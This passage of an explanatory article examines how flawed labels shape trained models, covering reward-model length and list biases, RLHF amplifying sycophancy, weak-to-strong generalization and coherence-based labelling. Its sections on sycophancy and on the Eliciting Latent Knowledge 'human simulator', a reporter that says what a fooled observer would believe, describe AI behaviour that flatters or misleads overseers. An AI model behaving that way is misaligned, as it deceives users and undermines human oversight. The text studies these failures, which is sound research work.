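EVA-02 is 16 points ahead where the original labels were right and more than 10 points behind where they were wrong. One would expect this if it had learned some of the labelling mistakes. Part of the difference could come from the relabelling, because the annotators could see the predictions of other models, including multimodal language models, and may have been influenced by them.

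### Longer answers and agreeable answers

Labels for chat models raise a similar problem, but it's harder to say what counts as a mistake. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people see two answers to a question and mark the one they prefer. A reward model then learns a score r for each answer, such that

P(answer 1 preferred) = σ(r₁ − r₂)

where σ is the logistic function. The intended concept is something like "the better answer", but people's choices also depend on style.

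*Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) cites an estimate that always choosing the longer answer matches 57.1% of the human labels in Chatbot Arena, where users compare two chatbots, and 57.7% in PRISM, another collection of human preferences. Guessing would match half. Length isn't purely a shortcut, because some longer answers are better. In one study the paper cites, balancing the data by length made a reward model less accurate overall and more than doubled its failures on questions where people preferred the longer answer.

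*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) examined 2,500 examples from the training data of popular reward models. People chose an answer 65.5% of the time when it was the only one of the two with a list or similar formatting, and 54.4% of the time when it was the only one with jargon. To see what reward models had learned from such data, the researchers had a language model rewrite answers to add one feature while changing little else. Four reward models preferred the version with a list in 89.5% of pairs and the longer version in 60.1%.

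People also liked the lists in these pairs, but the reward models disagreed with the human majority on jargon and vagueness more than half the time. Across all five features in the study, the correlation between a feature and the preferred answer was −0.12 for people and +0.36 for the reward models.

A reward model can exaggerate a preference even if it learns the proportions exactly. A 65.5% preference for lists corresponds to a score difference of log(0.655/0.345), or about 0.64. If two answers are otherwise equal, the one with the list gets the higher score every time, although people would choose it only about two times in three.

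Training a chat model on the scores exaggerates it further. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, analyse this for sycophancy, which they define as agreeing with a user's false belief. In the idealized case, training changes the probability of answer y to question x from π_base to

π(y | x) ∝ π_base(y | x) · e^(β · r(x, y))

where β is how hard training pushes towards high scores. Sycophancy rises if agreeing answers are over-represented among those with high scores, and falls if correcting answers are.

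Suppose a model agrees with a false belief 20% of the time, and annotators prefer the agreeing answer in 60% of comparisons. The score difference is log(0.6/0.4), so training multiplies the odds of agreeing by 1.5 to the power of β. The model then agrees 27% of the time with β = 1, 65% with β = 5, and 94% with β = 10. In Shapira and colleagues' experiments, such score differences were common and changed the models' behaviour in every configuration. They propose subtracting a penalty for agreement from the score, just large enough to stop sycophancy from rising.

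How strongly people prefer agreement is less clear. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) cites an analysis of existing preference data in which people were more likely to prefer answers that matched the user's views. But in Bharadwaj and colleagues' test, people chose the sycophantic rewrite only about half the time, while language models acting as judges chose it 75% to 85% of the time. Replacing human judges with language models could therefore make the bias toward agreement worse. The rewrites in that test were often crude flattery, which is easy to notice. A wrong answer that accepts the user's premise may be harder to spot.

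### When the annotators can be fooled

Better annotators can correct many of these mistakes. Volkov's team could look up a snake species, for example. Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021), in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, ask what happens if none of the annotators can tell that a label is wrong.

"Eliciting Latent Knowledge" describes a hypothetical AI system that guards a diamond in a vault and predicts what the cameras will show. Its builders train an added part, called a "reporter", to read the system's internal activations and answer questions such as "Is the diamond still there?". People label the training data by watching the camera footage. At least two rules could produce answers that match these labels. A direct translator reports what the system represents about the diamond, while a human simulator reports what a person watching the footage would believe.

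| Situation | Human label | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diamond in place | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Diamond stolen, empty stand visible | No | No | No |
| Diamond stolen, photograph of it held in front of the camera | Yes | No | Yes |

If the training data contain only the situations in the top two rows, the labels can't distinguish the two rules. If they also contain situations like the one in the bottom row, the labels favour the human simulator. More labels from the same people don't help. A picture of a cow on sand can correct the grass rule because an annotator recognizes the cow, but no annotator can supply the label needed to correct the human simulator.

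A network may still learn the direct translator because it's simpler. The system already represents the diamond, so reporting it might take less computation than simulating a person. But a system much more capable than people may represent the world in a way that is hard to translate into human concepts. It may also contain a good model of what people believe, since that helps to predict what they say and do. The truth directions in language models might likewise represent what people commonly believe rather than what is true.

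The argument shows that the labels don't determine which rule a network learns, but not that the network will learn the wrong one. As with Yudkowsky's count of possible concepts, the rule it learns depends on its inductive bias and, if it is pretrained, on the concepts it has already learned.

### Labels as pointers

If a model already has a concept, a few labels may be enough to indicate it, even if some are wrong. A user can test this by putting several labelled film reviews in a prompt and asking the model to label a new one. The model answers without any change to its weights.

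*In-Context Fixation* (Liu, 2026) cites a 2022 finding by Min and colleagues that replacing the labels on the examples in a prompt with random ones barely lowers accuracy. The model must then have learned to link a delighted review with the word "positive" during pretraining. The examples mainly indicate which task to do and which answers are possible.

Flipped labels are a stronger test, because every positive review is marked "negative". Wei and colleagues reported in 2023 that large models follow flipped labels more readily than small ones. In *Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning* (2025), small models' answers matched the flipped labels 51.6% of the time on one set of film reviews and 52.6% on another, so the models neither kept the usual meaning nor adopted the new one. But size isn't decisive, since *Understanding In-Context Learning Beyond Transformers* (2025) found that all the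 models it tested, including two with just over a billion parameters, could learn flipped labels on tasks such as recognizing hate speech.

One explanation treats the model as weighing two hypotheses, that "positive" has its usual meaning and that the meanings are swapped. Suppose the usual meaning starts out 1,000 times as likely, and each example multiplies or divides these odds by 4. Sixteen examples with random labels split about evenly between the hypotheses, so the odds stay near 1,000 to 1. After 16 examples with flipped labels, the swapped meaning is about four million times as likely as the usual one. Small models might shift the odds less with each example.

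Liu's own experiments don't fit this explanation well. When every example in the prompt had the same label, accuracy fell to 12% or less in six models on four tasks, even if the label was sensible. When the examples had nonsense labels such as "foo" and "bar", the models gave these words 42% to 67% of the probability, and gave "dog", a meaningful answer, less than 0.2%. Liu concludes that the models restrict their answers to the labels in the prompt, whether or not these make sense. In one small model, the middle layers encoded the right answer before later layers overrode it, so the labels in a prompt can change a model's answer without changing the concept.

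### Learning from a weaker teacher

Fine-tuning offers a similar test of whether a model can learn more than its labellers know. Nobody can yet check labels that are beyond all human judgment, so Burns and colleagues (2023) proposed an analogy in which a small model plays the part of the fallible human. *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) describes their procedure:

1. Fine-tune a small pretrained model on correct labels. This is the weak teacher.
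2. Have the teacher label new examples, and fine-tune a large pretrained model on these labels. This is the strong student.
3. Fine-tune another copy of the large model on correct labels, to find out how well it could have done.

The performance gap recovered (PGR) is the share of the possible improvement that the student achieves:

PGR = (student − teacher) / (ceiling − teacher)

If the teacher gets 60% right, the student 72% and the model trained on correct labels 80%, the PGR is 12/20, or 0.6. A student that only copies its teacher has a PGR of 0.

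A student model can be more accurate than its teacher for the same reason that a network can be more accurate than its labels. If the teacher's mistakes have no pattern the student can detect, they are harder to learn than a concept the student already has. Burns and colleagues strengthened this effect by adding a loss term that reinforces the student's confidence in its own answers. This helps if those answers are right, but it could equally entrench mistakes.

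Later work has found limits. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts* (2025), the student did worse than its teacher on 11 of 19 kinds of corruption, such as blur, in a data set of altered ImageNet pictures, so its PGR was negative. *Does Weak-to-strong Generalization Happen under Spurious Correlations?* (2025) mathematically divides the student's error into a part that comes from noisy labels and a part that comes from shortcuts. In this theory, a student learns less about the shortcut from its teacher if the two represent it differently. Errors are harder to correct when the teacher and student share the same blind spots, as when annotators all mislabel young camels.

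The size of the gap between teacher and student may matter too. *Contrastive Weak-to-strong Generalization* (2025) tested a related method for making chat models follow human preferences and found larger improvements when the two models were close in size. A student with 7 billion parameters improved more with a 7-billion-parameter teacher than with one of 1.5 billion. This is discouraging for the intended use, in which people would supervise systems far more capable than themselves.

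The analogy is also imperfect because language models learn from text that people wrote, so they have seen many human mistakes and can probably predict them well. A small model's mistakes are less familiar, so a student might ignore them but still imitate people's mistakes, as the human simulator does.

### Labels without annotators

If a pretrained model already has the intended concept, it may be possible to do without human labels. Wen and colleagues' internal coherence maximization searches for a set of labels that fit together according to the model itself. The version for large data sets in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025) works like this:

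1. The pretrained model labels all the examples.
2. A program resolves contradictions, such as when the model marks both "A is larger than B" and "B is larger than A" as true.
3. The program divides the examples into several parts. For each part, it trains a model on the labels of all the others and uses that model to relabel the part.
4. It resolves any new contradictions, combines the parts and trains the model on the new labels.
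5. It repeats steps 3 and 4 several times.

Relabelling tends to remove labels that don't fit the rest. For instance, if most true statements are labelled "true", a model trained on them will probably correct the label of a true statement marked "false".

*Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) reports that this method and several related ones have matched fine-tuning on correct labels. It explains their success as a form of regularization. A large model can fit almost any labels, so a close fit isn't enough, and the methods favor the set of labels with the highest joint probability under the pretrained model. The paper also notes that the process isn't really unsupervised, because the model was pretrained on a huge amount of human text.

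But coherent labels can be false. Suppose labeling 100 statements by whether they are true gives each label an average probability of 90% given the others, while labeling them by what most people believe gives 92%. The second set of labels is then about nine times as probable overall, because (0.92/0.90)^100 is about 9, so the method would choose it. The search uses no human labels, so annotators' mistakes can't affect it directly, but their misconceptions can still affect it through the pretraining text.

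It also can't find a concept if nothing in the model favors it over others. If a company wants to sort complaints by its own unusual refund rules, someone has to provide labels or write down the rules, because many other ways of sorting the complaints would be just as coherent.
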